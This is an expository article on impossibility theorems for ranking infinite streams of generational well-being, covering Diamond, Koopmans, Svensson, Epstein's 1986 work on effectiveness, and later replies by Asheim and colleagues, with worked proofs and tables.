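# Epstein's impossibility results for ranking the well-being of infinitely many generations

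## Equal treatment of infinitely many generations before 1986

Larry G. Epstein's impossibility results in welfare economics concern how to rank futures that never end. An impossibility result is a proof that no ranking can satisfy certain conditions together, even where each looks reasonable alone. Such rankings bear on policies that cut consumption today to benefit people born three centuries from now, which help some generations at the expense of others and have no identifiable last generation that they affect. Epstein studied the ranking of these futures in "Intergenerational Preference Orderings", published in *Social Choice and Welfare* in 1986.

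With a fixed, finite number of generations, one can add up their levels of well-being and prefer the larger total. This method treats all generations equally, and every gain raises the total. It breaks down with infinitely many generations. If everyone has the level 0.5 in one future and 0.6 in another, both totals are infinite, although every generation is better off in the second.

### Streams, orderings and the conditions on them

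A *utility stream* is an infinite list of numbers, one for each generation's level of well-being. In the stream (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …), every generation has a well-being level of 0.5. In the usual simplified model, each generation lives for one period, has a constant size, and is represented by its members' average well-being.

An *ordering* is a ranking of the streams that is transitive and complete. Transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Completeness means that any two streams are comparable, which is a strong demand. For example, generation 1 does better in (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5, …) and generation 2 does better in (0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, …), so a ranking that compares streams only where no generation would object leaves these two uncompared and is not an ordering.

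*Finite anonymity* is the equal-treatment condition that exchanging the well-being levels of finitely many generations leaves a stream equally good. So (0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, …) is exactly as good as (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, …), and the same would be true if the 0.9 went to generation 1,000 instead. On its own, the condition does not make (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) equally good, because turning one into the other takes infinitely many exchanges. It makes dates irrelevant but does not imply a preference for equality of well-being.

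Under the *strong Pareto* condition, one stream is better than another if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off, so (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, …) is better than (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …). Under *weak Pareto*, a stream is better if every generation is better off, so (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, …) is better than (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …), but the condition does not imply that a gain to generation 1 alone makes a stream better. In *On the Possibility of Continuous, Paretian and Egalitarian Evaluation of Infinite Utility*, Hara, Shinotsuka and colleagues (2006) remark that economists seldom question strong Pareto for finite populations, but that it has much less appeal for infinite ones, and they consider weak Pareto much safer.

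Finally, *sup continuity* means that the ranking does not jump between streams when the largest difference between them in any generation tends to zero. ("Sup" is short for supremum, the least upper bound of the differences, which is used when no difference is the largest.) Suppose (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …) is better than some stream w. Then (0.5 − 1/n, 0.5 − 1/n, …), which differs from it by 1/n in each generation, must also be better than w once n is large enough. The motive is that a tiny revision in the forecast of everyone's well-being should not overturn a clear preference.

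### Discounting, from Sidgwick to Koopmans

The obvious way to avoid an infinite total is to discount, giving later generations smaller and smaller weights so that the sum stays finite. Utilitarians objected to such weights long before economists wrote down axioms. Henry Sidgwick held that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". According to *The possibility of ordering infinite utility streams* (Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura, 2004), the anonymity condition expresses this view formally. Frank Ramsey, in a 1928 article on how much a nation ought to save, called discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination.

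Ramsey nevertheless used a discount rate in part of that article. Lauwers (2014) explains in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* that an undiscounted total gives no unique answer when many feasible paths have infinite totals. Ramsey's other way around this problem was to compare only paths that approach "bliss" fast enough. Bliss is the point at which either consumers want no more goods or further capital produces nothing more.

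Tjalling Koopmans then showed that discounting is hard to avoid. The postulates in his *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans 1960) do not mention a preference for the present. They are continuity, the existence of a best and a worst programme, sensitivity (a change in the first period's consumption can matter), the absence of complementarity between periods (what happens in some periods does not affect how one ranks alternatives in the others), and stationarity (if two programmes have the same first period, deleting it and moving everything else one period earlier does not change their ranking). Koopmans derived *impatience* from these postulates, at least for certain broad classes of programmes. Impatience is a preference, other things equal, for having the higher of two levels come earlier.

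A later version of the result, from 1972, is sharper. There Koopmans's conditions leave only rankings by a discounted sum,

(1 − α) · [u(x₁) + α·u(x₂) + α²·u(x₃) + …],

where α lies strictly between 0 and 1 and u converts each period's consumption into utility. With α = 0.9 and u(x) = x, the stream (1, 0, 0, …) scores 0.1 and (0, 1, 0, …) only 0.09. The postulates do not fix α, and a great deal hangs on it. In figures that Lauwers reproduces, one dollar invested for people 200 years away must return about 16 dollars to be worthwhile at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, and about 206 dollars at 2.7 per cent.

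Lauwers also gives an example in which a discounted sum ranks destroying a forest above using it sustainably. Sustainable use yields 0.25 to every generation for ever. Alternatively, n generations can limit their cutting and get 0.1 each, the next n can cut at full capacity and get 1 each, and every later generation gets 0 because the trees are gone. The sustainable stream scores 0.25. With α = 0.9862, which corresponds to the 1.4 per cent rate, the destructive stream scores about 0.302 when n is about 57.

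Koopmans did not object to neutrality as an ideal, but described a technical obstacle to it in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*: no utility function of all consumption paths is neutral about timing and also satisfies the other postulates. In a 1975 Nobel lecture, Koopmans defended a positive discount rate as "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin", since a permanent gain for countless distant generations could require a much poorer present. Kenneth Arrow later raised the same concern. If an investment by the first generation yields a permanent benefit, the undiscounted gain exceeds any finite loss, so equal treatment would require that generation to give up almost everything.

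### Diamond's theorem

Koopmans's postulates are numerous, and some are hard to believe. One is the absence of complementarity, yet well-being in one period surely affects how people value consumption in the next. Diamond (1965) showed in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* that giving up this postulate or stationarity is not enough to avoid impatience. The theorem, which Diamond credits to Menahem Yaari, is that no ordering of streams with levels between 0 and 1 satisfies finite anonymity, strong Pareto and sup continuity together.

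The proof needs one pair of streams. Let r₁, r₂, r₃, … be a list of all the rational numbers strictly between 0 and 1, each appearing once, and put

x = (0, r₁, r₂, r₃, …) and y = (1, r₁, r₂, r₃, …).

Only generation 1 fares differently in the two streams, and it fares better in y. By strong Pareto, y is better than x.

For any positive whole number n, the levels 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n−1)/n all occur in x. In the same n positions, y has the levels 1, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n−1)/n. We can rearrange y within those positions to put 1/n where x has 0, 2/n where x has 1/n, and so on, up to 1 where x has (n−1)/n. Each of these n generations then has exactly 1/n more than in x, and all the others have the same as in x.

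For n = 4, with the rationals listed as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5 and so on, the streams begin like this:

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 |
| y | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 |
| y rearranged | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/5 |

Generations 1, 2, 5 and 6 have traded places in y, and the largest gap between y and x has shrunk from 1 to 1/4. With n = 100, the gap is 0.01.

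Each rearrangement moves only n generations, so by finite anonymity every rearranged version is exactly as good as y. These versions get arbitrarily close to x as n grows. If y were better than x, then by sup continuity y would also be better than the rearranged versions for large enough n, but they are exactly as good as y. So y cannot be better than x, which contradicts strong Pareto.

This cannot happen with a fixed number N of generations. The levels in y would add up to 1 more than those in x, rearranging them would not change either total, and so some generation would always be at least 1/N better off. With infinitely many generations, one can spread a gain of 1 ever more thinly, and under sup continuity such a gain vanishes in the limit.

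The theorem needs all three conditions. A discounted sum with increasing u satisfies strong Pareto and sup continuity but not finite anonymity. Ranking streams by their greatest lower bound, in the spirit of John Rawls's concern for the worst off, satisfies finite anonymity and sup continuity but not even weak Pareto. For example, (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) and (0, 0, 0, …) both have greatest lower bound 0, although every generation is better off in the first.

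### Svensson's orderings

That leaves sup continuity as the condition to give up. Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, proved that without it some ordering satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. The construction starts from an incomplete ranking, Patrick Suppes's grading principle, which ranks x at least as good as y if the levels of finitely many generations in y can be rearranged so that no generation has more than it has in x. For example, (0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, …) is better than (0.1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, …), because swapping the first two levels of the latter gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, …), which is lower than the former for the first two generations and equal for the rest. But the principle does not rank (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5, …) against (0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, …), because no finite rearrangement of either leaves every generation with at most what it has in the other.

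Svensson filled such gaps with a theorem that goes back to Edward Szpilrajn in 1930. Any transitive ranking in which each item is at least as good as itself has a completion, an ordering that keeps every strict preference and every tie of the original and ranks the pairs the original left unranked. A completion of the Suppes principle therefore inherits finite anonymity and strong Pareto. Bossert and colleagues later proved the converse, that every ordering satisfying both conditions is a completion of the Suppes principle.

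Svensson's theorem does not supply a rule for ranking streams. Its proof uses Szpilrajn's result, which rests on the axiom of choice. This axiom lets mathematicians assume infinitely many arbitrary selections without a recipe for making them. The theorem therefore shows that some ordering ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, …) against (0, 1, 0, 1, …), but not how it should rank them. Later work showed that no explicit rule can produce such an ordering, and Basu and Mitra proved in 2003 that no assignment of one real number to each stream can reproduce one. Lauwers therefore thinks Svensson's existence proof contributes almost nothing to the question of how to rank streams. Bossert and colleagues view it more favorably. They regard continuity as a technical requirement, not an ethical one, and do not consider its loss a serious defect. They have a point about consistency, since the theorem shows that equal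 treatment and strong Pareto do not contradict each other, but it gives a planner no ordering to use.

### Which streams count as close

Svensson kept a form of continuity. Whether a ranking is continuous depends on the measure of distance, and for infinite streams different measures give very different conditions. Continuity is a stronger condition when the measure counts more streams as close. At one extreme, no two distinct streams count as close, and every ordering is continuous.

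Svensson measured the distance between two streams by adding up their differences across all generations and capping the total at 1. In Diamond's proof, the rearranged y differs from x by 1/n in exactly n generations. These differences always add up to 1, so on this measure the rearranged streams never approach x, and the contradiction does not arise. According to Alcantud (2012), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, some of Svensson's orderings are continuous in this sense, anonymous and strongly Paretian.

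Diamond also considered the product topology, under which streams are close when they nearly agree over a long opening stretch, whatever happens afterwards. In an example from Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026), *Future-blindness and the product topology*, generation i gets one unit of well-being and every other generation gets nothing. As i grows, the stream stays at a sup distance of 1 from (0, 0, 0, …), but in the product topology it converges to (0, 0, 0, …), as if a benefit faded merely by being late. Sup continuity allows impatience, since discounted sums satisfy it, but does not require it.

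Campbell (1985), in *Impossibility theorems and infinite horizon planning*, examined a measure in which the distance between two streams is 1 divided by the number of the first period in which they differ. Streams that first differ in period 100 are 0.01 apart, however much they differ from then on, while even a slight difference in period 1 puts them 1 apart. As Alcantud reports the theorem, the only ranking that is anonymous and continuous in this sense is the trivial one, on which all streams are equally good. The theorem does not require a Pareto condition.

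For orderings, a short argument shows why. Keeping the first m levels of any stream and replacing all later ones with 0 gives a shortened stream. By finite anonymity, moving those m levels any distance into the future gives an equally good stream. The further they move, the longer the opening run of zeros, and the closer the stream comes to (0, 0, 0, …). By continuity, the shortened stream is therefore exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, …). As m grows, the shortened streams agree with the original over longer and longer opening stretches, so by continuity the original is also exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, …). This holds for any stream, so all streams are equally good. The argument also covers the product topology, because every ordering that is continuous there is also continuous in Campbell's sense.

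| Measure of distance | Two streams are close when | Orderings with finite anonymity and this continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Product topology | they nearly agree over a long opening stretch | only the trivial one |
| Campbell's | they agree exactly over a long opening stretch | only the trivial one |
| Sup distance | they nearly agree in every generation | some exist, none with strong Pareto |
| Svensson's | their differences add up to very little | some exist with strong Pareto |

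Svensson concluded that a continuity assumption on such streams "reflects a value judgement". The table supports this, since the choice of measure determines much of what equal treatment can achieve. Lauwers (1997), in *Continuity and equity with infinite horizons*, later called the content of continuity "manipulable".

Continuity is still useful in practice, because a continuous ranking of a compact set always has a best element. In a standard economy the set of feasible paths is compact in the product topology, which means, roughly, that feasible paths cannot approach a limit that is not itself feasible. The guarantee of a best element mattered to Campbell, whose references include three papers on the existence of maximal elements, options that no other option beats. But in the product topology, a continuous ranking that treats generations equally must be indifferent between all streams.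 Svensson's stricter distance allows equal treatment, but it makes far fewer sets compact and so gives no comparable guarantee. In 1986 it was therefore an open question whether an ordering that treats generations equally, continuous or not, could have a best path in the economies that planners study, a property known as effectiveness.

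## What Epstein proved in 1986

Epstein's 1986 paper contains an impossibility theorem about saving. According to *Infinite-horizon choice functions* (Asheim, Bossert and colleagues, 2006), the theorem shows that a group of standard axioms is incompatible with a *substitution property*, which requires that for every constant consumption path there is a better path with lower consumption in the first period. Epstein also studies a kind of economy simple enough to show whether a best path exists.

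A *consumption path* lists how much each successive generation consumes. If more consumption means more well-being, on the same scale for every generation, then finite anonymity and the Pareto conditions apply to these paths just as they do to utility streams.

### Sacrifices by the first generation

The substitution property allows a society to save. For example, under a normalized discounted sum with α = 0.9 and u(x) = x, the path (1, 1, 1, …) scores 1 and (0.9, 1.2, 1.2, …) scores 1.17, so the gains to later generations outweigh the loss to generation 1. The property is a weak requirement, since the sacrifice may be tiny and the later gains arbitrarily large.

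Rawls's maximin rule, which ranks paths by the consumption of the worst-off generation, fails even this. If generation 1 gets less than 1, so does the worst-off generation, and the path cannot be better than (1, 1, 1, …). Suppose a society starts with 21 units of a resource, and whatever it leaves unused grows by 5 per cent per period. It can consume 1 unit in every period for ever, because the remaining 20 units grow back to 21. If generation 1 consumes only 0.9, every later generation can consume 1.005. Maximin ranks this second path below the first, and would do so even if the later gains were a thousand times larger. Under maximin, a society that starts poor therefore stays poor. *Intergenerational preference orderings* cites "Rawlsian Growth", an article about capital and maximin justice between generations.

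Epstein's theorem implies that anyone who keeps the standard axioms must accept that, for at least one constant path, no gain to later generations, however large, justifies any sacrifice by the first. How troubling this is depends on the axioms, which Asheim, Bossert and colleagues do not list. The axioms must require more than an ordering that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto, because such an ordering can also satisfy the substitution property.

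The following ranking shows this. One path ranks at least as high as another if, from some generation on, its running total of consumption never falls below the other's. Swapping consumption levels among finitely many generations leaves the running totals unchanged after the last of them, so the ranking satisfies finite anonymity. A gain to one generation raises every total from then on, so it also satisfies strong Pareto. It places (0.9, 1.2, 1.2, …) above (1, 1, 1, …) because the first path's total is ahead from generation 2 onwards. Some pairs are left unranked, but Svensson's method ranks them too without reversing the order of any other pair.

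### Plans that later generations would keep

Epstein's paper also cites "Some Notes on Time Inconsistency and Rawls' Maximin Criterion". A plan is *time-consistent* if later generations, applying the same ranking to the stock they inherit, would choose to continue it. Otherwise, the first generation's choice of a best path may have little effect, because later generations can choose again.

Stationarity, one of Koopmans's postulates, rules out such revisions to a best plan. Suppose a path is best for the initial stock, but generation 2 could use its inheritance for something better than the rest of the path. Adding generation 1's consumption to the start of both continuations gives the original path and a revised one. By stationarity, the revised path is better, and it was feasible from the start, so the original could not have been the best path.

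Maximin is not stationary. It ranks (1, 2, 2, …) and (1, 3, 3, …) as equally good because the worst-off generation has 1 in both. Once generation 1 is gone, it ranks (3, 3, …) above (2, 2, …). If both paths were feasible, generation 1 could choose the first path without violating the rule, and generation 2 would then abandon it. This problem does not arise in the economy with 21 units because maximin selects 1 unit for everyone, so each generation inherits 21 units and the rule selects the same path again.

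### From continuity to effectiveness

Continuity cannot guarantee that a best path exists when all generations are treated equally. *Justifying Sustainability* (Asheim, Buchholz and Tungodden, 1999), citing Epstein, explains that for relevant classes of economies, no measure of distance gives both a compact feasible set and a continuous ordering that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto.

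That does not rule out best paths. For example, a ranking that orders the numbers from 0 to 1 by size but puts 0.5 above all the others is discontinuous at 0.5, yet it has a best element. Epstein made the general point in *Impatience*, an entry in the *New Palgrave* dictionary of economics first published in 1987. Epstein wrote that continuity is "at best sufficient and definitely not necessary" for a best path, and so "it seems more pertinent to investigate the link between effectiveness and impatience directly". The question is then whether a ranking must be impatient to be effective in a relevant set of economies.

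A ranking is *effective* in an economy if, for every starting stock, there is at least one feasible path that no other feasible path beats. If the ranking is an ordering, such a path is at least as good as every other feasible path. Asheim, Buchholz and Tungodden trace the concern with effectiveness back to Koopmans, who postulated that a best programme exists. His postulate concerned the set of all programmes, whereas effectiveness requires an unbeaten path in each feasible set, which depends on what the economy can produce.

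The new question does not involve any measure of distance between streams, so it avoids the value judgement that Svensson found in choosing one. It also makes sense for incomplete rankings. But the answer depends on which economies count as relevant, and people can disagree about that too.

### Linear technologies

Epstein worked with linear technologies, in which the feasible set looks like a household's budget. Each period has a fixed positive price, and a path is feasible if its total cost does not exceed the initial wealth.

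The resource that grows by 5 per cent is an example. To consume 1 unit one period from now, society must set aside 1/1.05 units today, and for 1 unit a hundred periods from now it needs only about 0.008. If the initial stock is x, the growth rate is r and consumption is y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on, counting the present as period 0, the feasible paths are exactly those with

y₀ + y₁/(1 + r) + y₂/(1 + r)² + … ≤ x.

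Asheim, Bossert and colleagues credit Epstein with this observation. It holds because the stock at the start of period t, divided by (1 + r)ᵗ, equals x minus the present value of everything consumed before t. Therefore, no generation consumes more than it inherits if and only if the total present value of consumption never exceeds x.

Prices need not fall at a constant rate. In general, the price in one period divided by the price in the next gives the return on saving: if prices fall from 1 to 1/2, a unit saved becomes two units. Asheim, Buchholz and Tungodden mention the prices 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which describe an economy whose returns dwindle. With an initial wealth of 1, it develops like this if nobody consumes anything:

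| Period | Price of one unit | Return on saving until the next period | Untouched stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 33% | 3 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 10% | 10 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 1% | 100 |

The untouched stock grows by one unit per period. Saving always pays, but less and less.

### An economy with no best path

No ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto is effective in this economy. Asheim, Buchholz and Tungodden derive this for every linear technology in which prices fall each period but sum to infinity.

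Suppose generation 1 consumes the entire wealth, which gives (1, 0, 0, …). By finite anonymity, (0, 1, 0, …) is equally good, and it costs 1/2. Society can spend the other half on a second unit for generation 2, which gives (0, 2, 0, …). By strong Pareto, this is better than (0, 1, 0, …) and hence better than the original path. The same reasoning shows that (0, 0, 3, 0, …) is better still, and then (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, …). Each postponement is an improvement, but if society postpones consumption forever, no generation consumes anything.

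The argument works for any path on which consumption falls at some point. Let generation t have c and the next generation have a smaller amount d. Exchanging the two amounts leaves the path equally good and frees

(1/t − 1/(t + 1)) · (c − d)

of wealth, which is more than zero. Society can use this wealth to give somebody more without taking anything from anyone else. An unbeaten path can therefore never fall.

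But society cannot afford a path that never falls, unless it gives nothing to anyone. If generation T gets a positive amount c, every later generation gets at least c, and the cost is at least

c · (1/T + 1/(T + 1) + 1/(T + 2) + …).

This sum is infinite. For T = 1, the terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the four terms from 1/5 to 1/8, the next eight, and so on. Starting at a later T removes only finitely many terms. A constant level of 0.1 exhausts the wealth after 12,366 generations. Lower positive levels last much longer, but none lasts for ever. That leaves only (0, 0, 0, …), which every other feasible path beats, so no feasible path is unbeaten.

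The proof uses neither continuity nor completeness, so it applies to the orderings whose existence Svensson proved and to the much weaker Suppes principle. Its only conditions are equal treatment, strong Pareto and the transitivity of the ranking, so one cannot attribute the conflict to a technical condition, as one can in Diamond's theorem.

The same argument in reverse answers Epstein's question for this economy. If an ordering satisfies strong Pareto and has a best path here, consumption must fall somewhere on that path, because any path that never falls is either unaffordable or provides no consumption at all. Swapping the two levels at that point, so that the later generation gets the higher one, frees some wealth. Spending that wealth produces a path better than the one with the swap alone. The best path is at least as good as this improved path, so the ordering is impatient in that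 it ranks the best path strictly above the one that differs only by the swap.

A discounted sum is one such ordering. With α = 0.9 and logarithmic utility, the best plan is to spend a fraction 0.1 · 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ of the wealth on generation t, for whom each unit of wealth buys t units of consumption. Consumption rises from 0.1 for generation 1 and 0.18 for generation 2 to a peak of about 0.39 for generations 9 and 10. It then declines towards zero, reaching about 0.0003 for generation 100. The ordering is effective because it lets consumption dwindle in the distant future.

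### Whether effectiveness requires discounting

The example with prices 1/t shows that the ordering must favour an earlier generation in at least one comparison involving the best path. It does not show that later generations count for less in every comparison, or that their weights shrink at a constant rate. Some of the literature draws a broader conclusion from results like this. *The Malleability of Undiscounted Utilitarianism as a Criterion of Intergenerational Justice* (2000) describes it as the argument that any complete ordering that guarantees an optimal allocation must involve discounting.

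The result also depends heavily on the word "guarantee". A ranking that guarantees a best path in every linear technology must provide one when prices are 1/t, and equal treatment then fails. Those prices imply returns that sink towards zero, which is a special assumption. With a steady return of 5 per cent, the sum of the prices is finite and the proof does not work. One can defend the wider requirement by arguing that nobody knows what returns will be in a thousand years, and that a principle of justice should not depend on the answer.

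An equal-treatment ranking still has some use where no best path exists. It places (0, 2, 0, …) above (1, 0, 0, …) and rejects every plan that lets consumption fall. Similarly, someone who may name any whole number and receive that many dollars has no best choice, but nobody concludes from this that preferring more money to less is a mistake.

### Rules that choose a path directly

Epstein's other 1986 paper, *Intergenerational consumption rules*, studies rules that select a single path from each feasible set rather than rank streams. Such a rule resolves the conflict between generations in each economy without comparing paths that the economy cannot produce. The model has an infinite horizon, one consumption good and one consumer alive at any instant, who represents a generation.

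The *egalitarian* rule selects the largest constant path that is feasible. In the economy with 21 units and 5 per cent growth, everyone gets 1. Under a *utilitarian* rule, by contrast, how much one generation gets relative to another can depend on prices. For example, the undiscounted sum of utilities with u(c) = −1/c is greatest in the same economy when generation 1 gets about 0.51 and each later generation gets about 2.5 per cent more than the one before. The first 28 generations then get less than they would under the egalitarian rule, and all later ones get more, even though the sum weights all generations equally. This happens because saved goods grow, which lowers the price of later consumption.

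Epstein characterised these rules with seven axioms: efficiency, positivity, equity, symmetry, homogeneity, consistency and continuity. Each is a condition on the rule that selects paths. The first six lead to a rule made up of various utilitarian and egalitarian components. Adding continuity singles out the egalitarian rule for some prices and the utilitarian rule for others.

Two examples show why the range of prices matters. At prices 1/t, the only constant path that society can afford is (0, 0, 0, …), so under the egalitarian rule it would leave all its wealth unspent. At prices 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, with wealth 1, the egalitarian rule gives everyone about 0.61. But the sum with u(c) = −1/c fails at these prices, because it requires consumption that rises in proportion to t, and such a path costs a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

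Another theorem characterises the egalitarian rule in a somewhat broader class of economies. Epstein proved it using a weakened form of the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, a consistency condition on choices. Under the usual form, a rule that selects one path when another is feasible never selects the second from a set that also contains the first.

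## When equal treatment does leave a best path: replies from 1991 to 2006

At prices 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, equal treatment and strong Pareto imply that every feasible path is worse than some other feasible path. Several replies to this kind of result concern economies in which saving earns a higher return.

In *Unjust intergenerational allocations*, Asheim (1991) responded to faults in the two usual criteria. Maximin can keep a poor society poor if each generation cares only about itself, while maximizing a discounted sum can drive consumption towards zero even where unlimited growth is feasible. Asheim proposed ruling out a path as *unjust* if another feasible path has more total consumption and less relative inequality.

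Suppose there are only two generations, and each unit the first saves becomes two units for the second. If the first starts with 0.8 units, they can consume 0.6 and 0.4. But they can also consume 0.5 and 0.6, which is more in total (1.1 instead of 1) and more equally divided, so the first plan is unjust. When waiting is productive in this way, only efficient and non-decreasing paths pass the test. A path is *efficient* if no feasible path gives some generation more and none less, and *non-decreasing* if no generation gets less than the one before it.

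Asheim then supposed that each generation cares about its successors but discounts their utility, and considered which of the remaining paths such generations would choose. In certain productive economies, maximin combined with the same altruism and a time-consistency condition leads to the same choice.

Asheim's test requires a scale on which one can add up different generations' consumption and measure inequality. In a 1999 memorandum, published in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management* in 2001, Asheim, Buchholz and Tungodden assumed only that one can tell which of two generations is better off, not by how much.

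### The Suppes–Sen principle

Their main tool was the grading principle from which Svensson had built complete orderings, now usually called the *Suppes–Sen principle*. It ranks one path above another if a finite rearrangement of the first *Pareto-dominates* the second, meaning it gives no generation less and at least one generation more.

A simple way to apply it is to find a generation after which the first path never gives less than the second, sort each path's levels up to that generation from lowest to highest, and compare them position by position. For example, (0.3, 0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, …) beats (0.7, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, …), because the first three levels sort into 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 in the first path and 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 in the second.

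If the principle rules out a path, so does every transitive ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto, whether it adds up utilities or gives priority to the worst off.

### Two productivity conditions

Asheim and colleagues adopted Epstein's focus on effectiveness and asked which economies leave an unbeaten path. They used two conditions.

- *Immediate productivity*: if a feasible path gives one generation more than the next, society can swap the two levels and have something left over.
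- *Eventual productivity*: whatever stock a generation inherits, there is an efficient path that gives it and all its successors the same level.

In a linear technology, immediate productivity means that prices fall in every period, and eventual productivity means that the sum of all prices is finite. Neither condition implies the other. The prices 1/t fall in every period but have an infinite sum, while the prices 1, 2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … add up to 4 but rise in the second period.

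Both conditions can also hold when technology is not linear, as in the simplest growth model, where output depends on a single capital stock and rises with it. An economy that needs an exhaustible resource such as oil may not satisfy eventual productivity. If output is K^α·R^β, where K is capital and R is the amount of the resource used that period, eventual productivity holds when α is greater than β. Roughly, capital must matter more to production than the resource does, so that accumulating capital can make up for using less and less of the resource.

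### From productivity to a best path

Under immediate productivity, the paths unbeaten under the Suppes–Sen principle are exactly the efficient, non-decreasing ones. Epstein's swapping argument rules out all the others. For the converse, suppose a feasible path v beats an efficient, non-decreasing path u. We sort the early levels of v from lowest to highest, as far as the rearrangement extends. The sorted path is feasible because it can be reached through a series of swaps, each of which moves a higher level to a later date. The sorted path then Pareto-dominates u, which is impossible because u is efficient.

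These paths are also time-consistent. If a path is efficient and non-decreasing from the start, the rest of it is too for any later generation that inherits the stock the path leaves at that point.

Asheim and colleagues used this result to show that, under immediate productivity, every ranking with finite anonymity and strong Pareto rejects all unsustainable paths. In their definition, a generation behaves *sustainably* if what it leaves behind allows every later generation to be at least as well off as it is. Every generation on a non-decreasing path does so, because its successors are at least as well off. But a sustainable path can sometimes decrease, because a generation that makes a large sacrifice for its successors may end up worse off than its predecessor while behaving sustainably.

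None of this guarantees that an efficient, non-decreasing path exists, and at prices 1/t none does. Eventual productivity guarantees an efficient constant path. Rearranging a constant path changes nothing, so another path could beat it only by Pareto-dominating it, which is impossible because the constant path is efficient. The Suppes–Sen principle is therefore effective in every economy with eventual productivity.

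That principle is incomplete, but Asheim and colleagues also found an effective ordering based on *leximin*, which compares the worst-off generations first, then the second worst-off if those are tied, and so on. For infinite paths, one sorts the first T levels of each path from lowest to highest and compares the levels at the first position where they differ. A path ranks at least as high as another if, for every T from some point on, its level at that position is higher or the sorted levels are all equal. Unlike maximin, leximin satisfies strong Pareto, so it ranks (1, 3, 3, …) above (1, 2, 2, …).

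Leximin ranks an efficient constant path above every other feasible path. If the constant path gives every generation m, any other feasible path must give some generation less than m, since otherwise it would Pareto-dominate the constant path. Once the comparison includes that generation, the other path's lowest level is below m, so leximin ranks the constant path higher.

Some pairs of paths remain unranked because which path ranks higher keeps changing as T grows. Asheim and colleagues used Svensson's theorem to complete the ranking. The constant path is best however these gaps are filled, because leximin already ranks it above all its feasible rivals. A planner can therefore identify the best path without knowing the whole ordering, so Lauwers's complaint that Svensson's existence proof offers no guidance has less force here.

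Asheim and colleagues concluded that the earlier literature had left an "exaggerated" impression that one cannot treat generations equally. They had in mind statements such as Diamond's about "the impossibility of treating all time periods the same". Their result also answers Epstein's question for this class of economies by showing that an ordering can be effective in all of them without being impatient.

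### An economy whose stock doubles

The prices 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … describe an economy in which whatever society saves doubles by the next period. They fall in every period and add up to 2, so both productivity conditions hold. With an initial wealth of 1, society can give every generation 1/2. The first generation consumes half of the stock, the other half doubles, and the next generation again starts with 1. The path is efficient because it uses the entire budget. No feasible path is better under the Suppes–Sen principle, and it is the best one under leximin.

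An undiscounted sum of utilities also treats generations equally, but whether a best path exists depends on the utility function. Since the sums may be infinite, one path counts as better than another if its running total of utility eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed amount.

With logarithmic utility, no best path exists. Starting from 1/2 for everyone, doubling the consumption of generation 11 and all its successors requires only 1/1024 of a unit. If generation 1 gives this up, its consumption falls from 0.5 to about 0.499 and its utility by about 0.002, while the utility of every generation from the eleventh onwards rises by about 0.69. Leximin ranks the new path below the original because it leaves generation 1 with less than 1/2.

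A similar trade improves on any feasible path that gives every generation something. The later the tail of a path begins, the fewer resources it requires, and this amount tends to zero. We can therefore choose a tail that requires no more than half of generation 1's consumption, and double it by taking that amount from generation 1. Generation 1 loses at most log 2, and every generation in the tail gains log 2. A path that gives some generation nothing is not best either, because log 0 is minus infinity.

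With utility −1/c, a best path does exist. It begins

0.293, 0.414, 0.586, 0.828, …

and grows by a factor of √2 in each period. To see that it is best, write p₁, p₂, … for the prices. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every path satisfies

(1/c₁ + 1/c₂ + …) · (p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …) ≥ (√p₁ + √p₂ + …)².

The second factor on the left is the cost of the path, which is at most 1, and the right-hand side is about 11.66, so the first factor is at least about 11.66. Total utility is minus the first factor, so it is at most about −11.66. Only the path above reaches this bound.

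The two functions differ in how they value gains to the rich. Under logarithmic utility, doubling somebody's consumption adds the same utility however much they already have. Under −1/c, doubling it adds 1/(2c), which tends to zero as consumption grows, so at some point further sacrifices for much richer successors stop being worthwhile.

Changing the economy can again leave no best path, even when eventual productivity holds. The table also covers prices that fall more slowly but still have a finite sum, and Epstein's prices 1/t. Initial wealth is 1 in every case.

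| Ranking | Prices 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | Prices 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | Prices 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 1/2 for everyone | about 0.61 for everyone | no best path |
| Undiscounted sum of −1/c | rising path from 0.293 | no best path | no best path |
| Undiscounted sum of log c | no best path | no best path | no best path |

So whether equal treatment permits a best path depends on the economy and on what else the ranking requires.

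### How much an undiscounted sum asks of early generations

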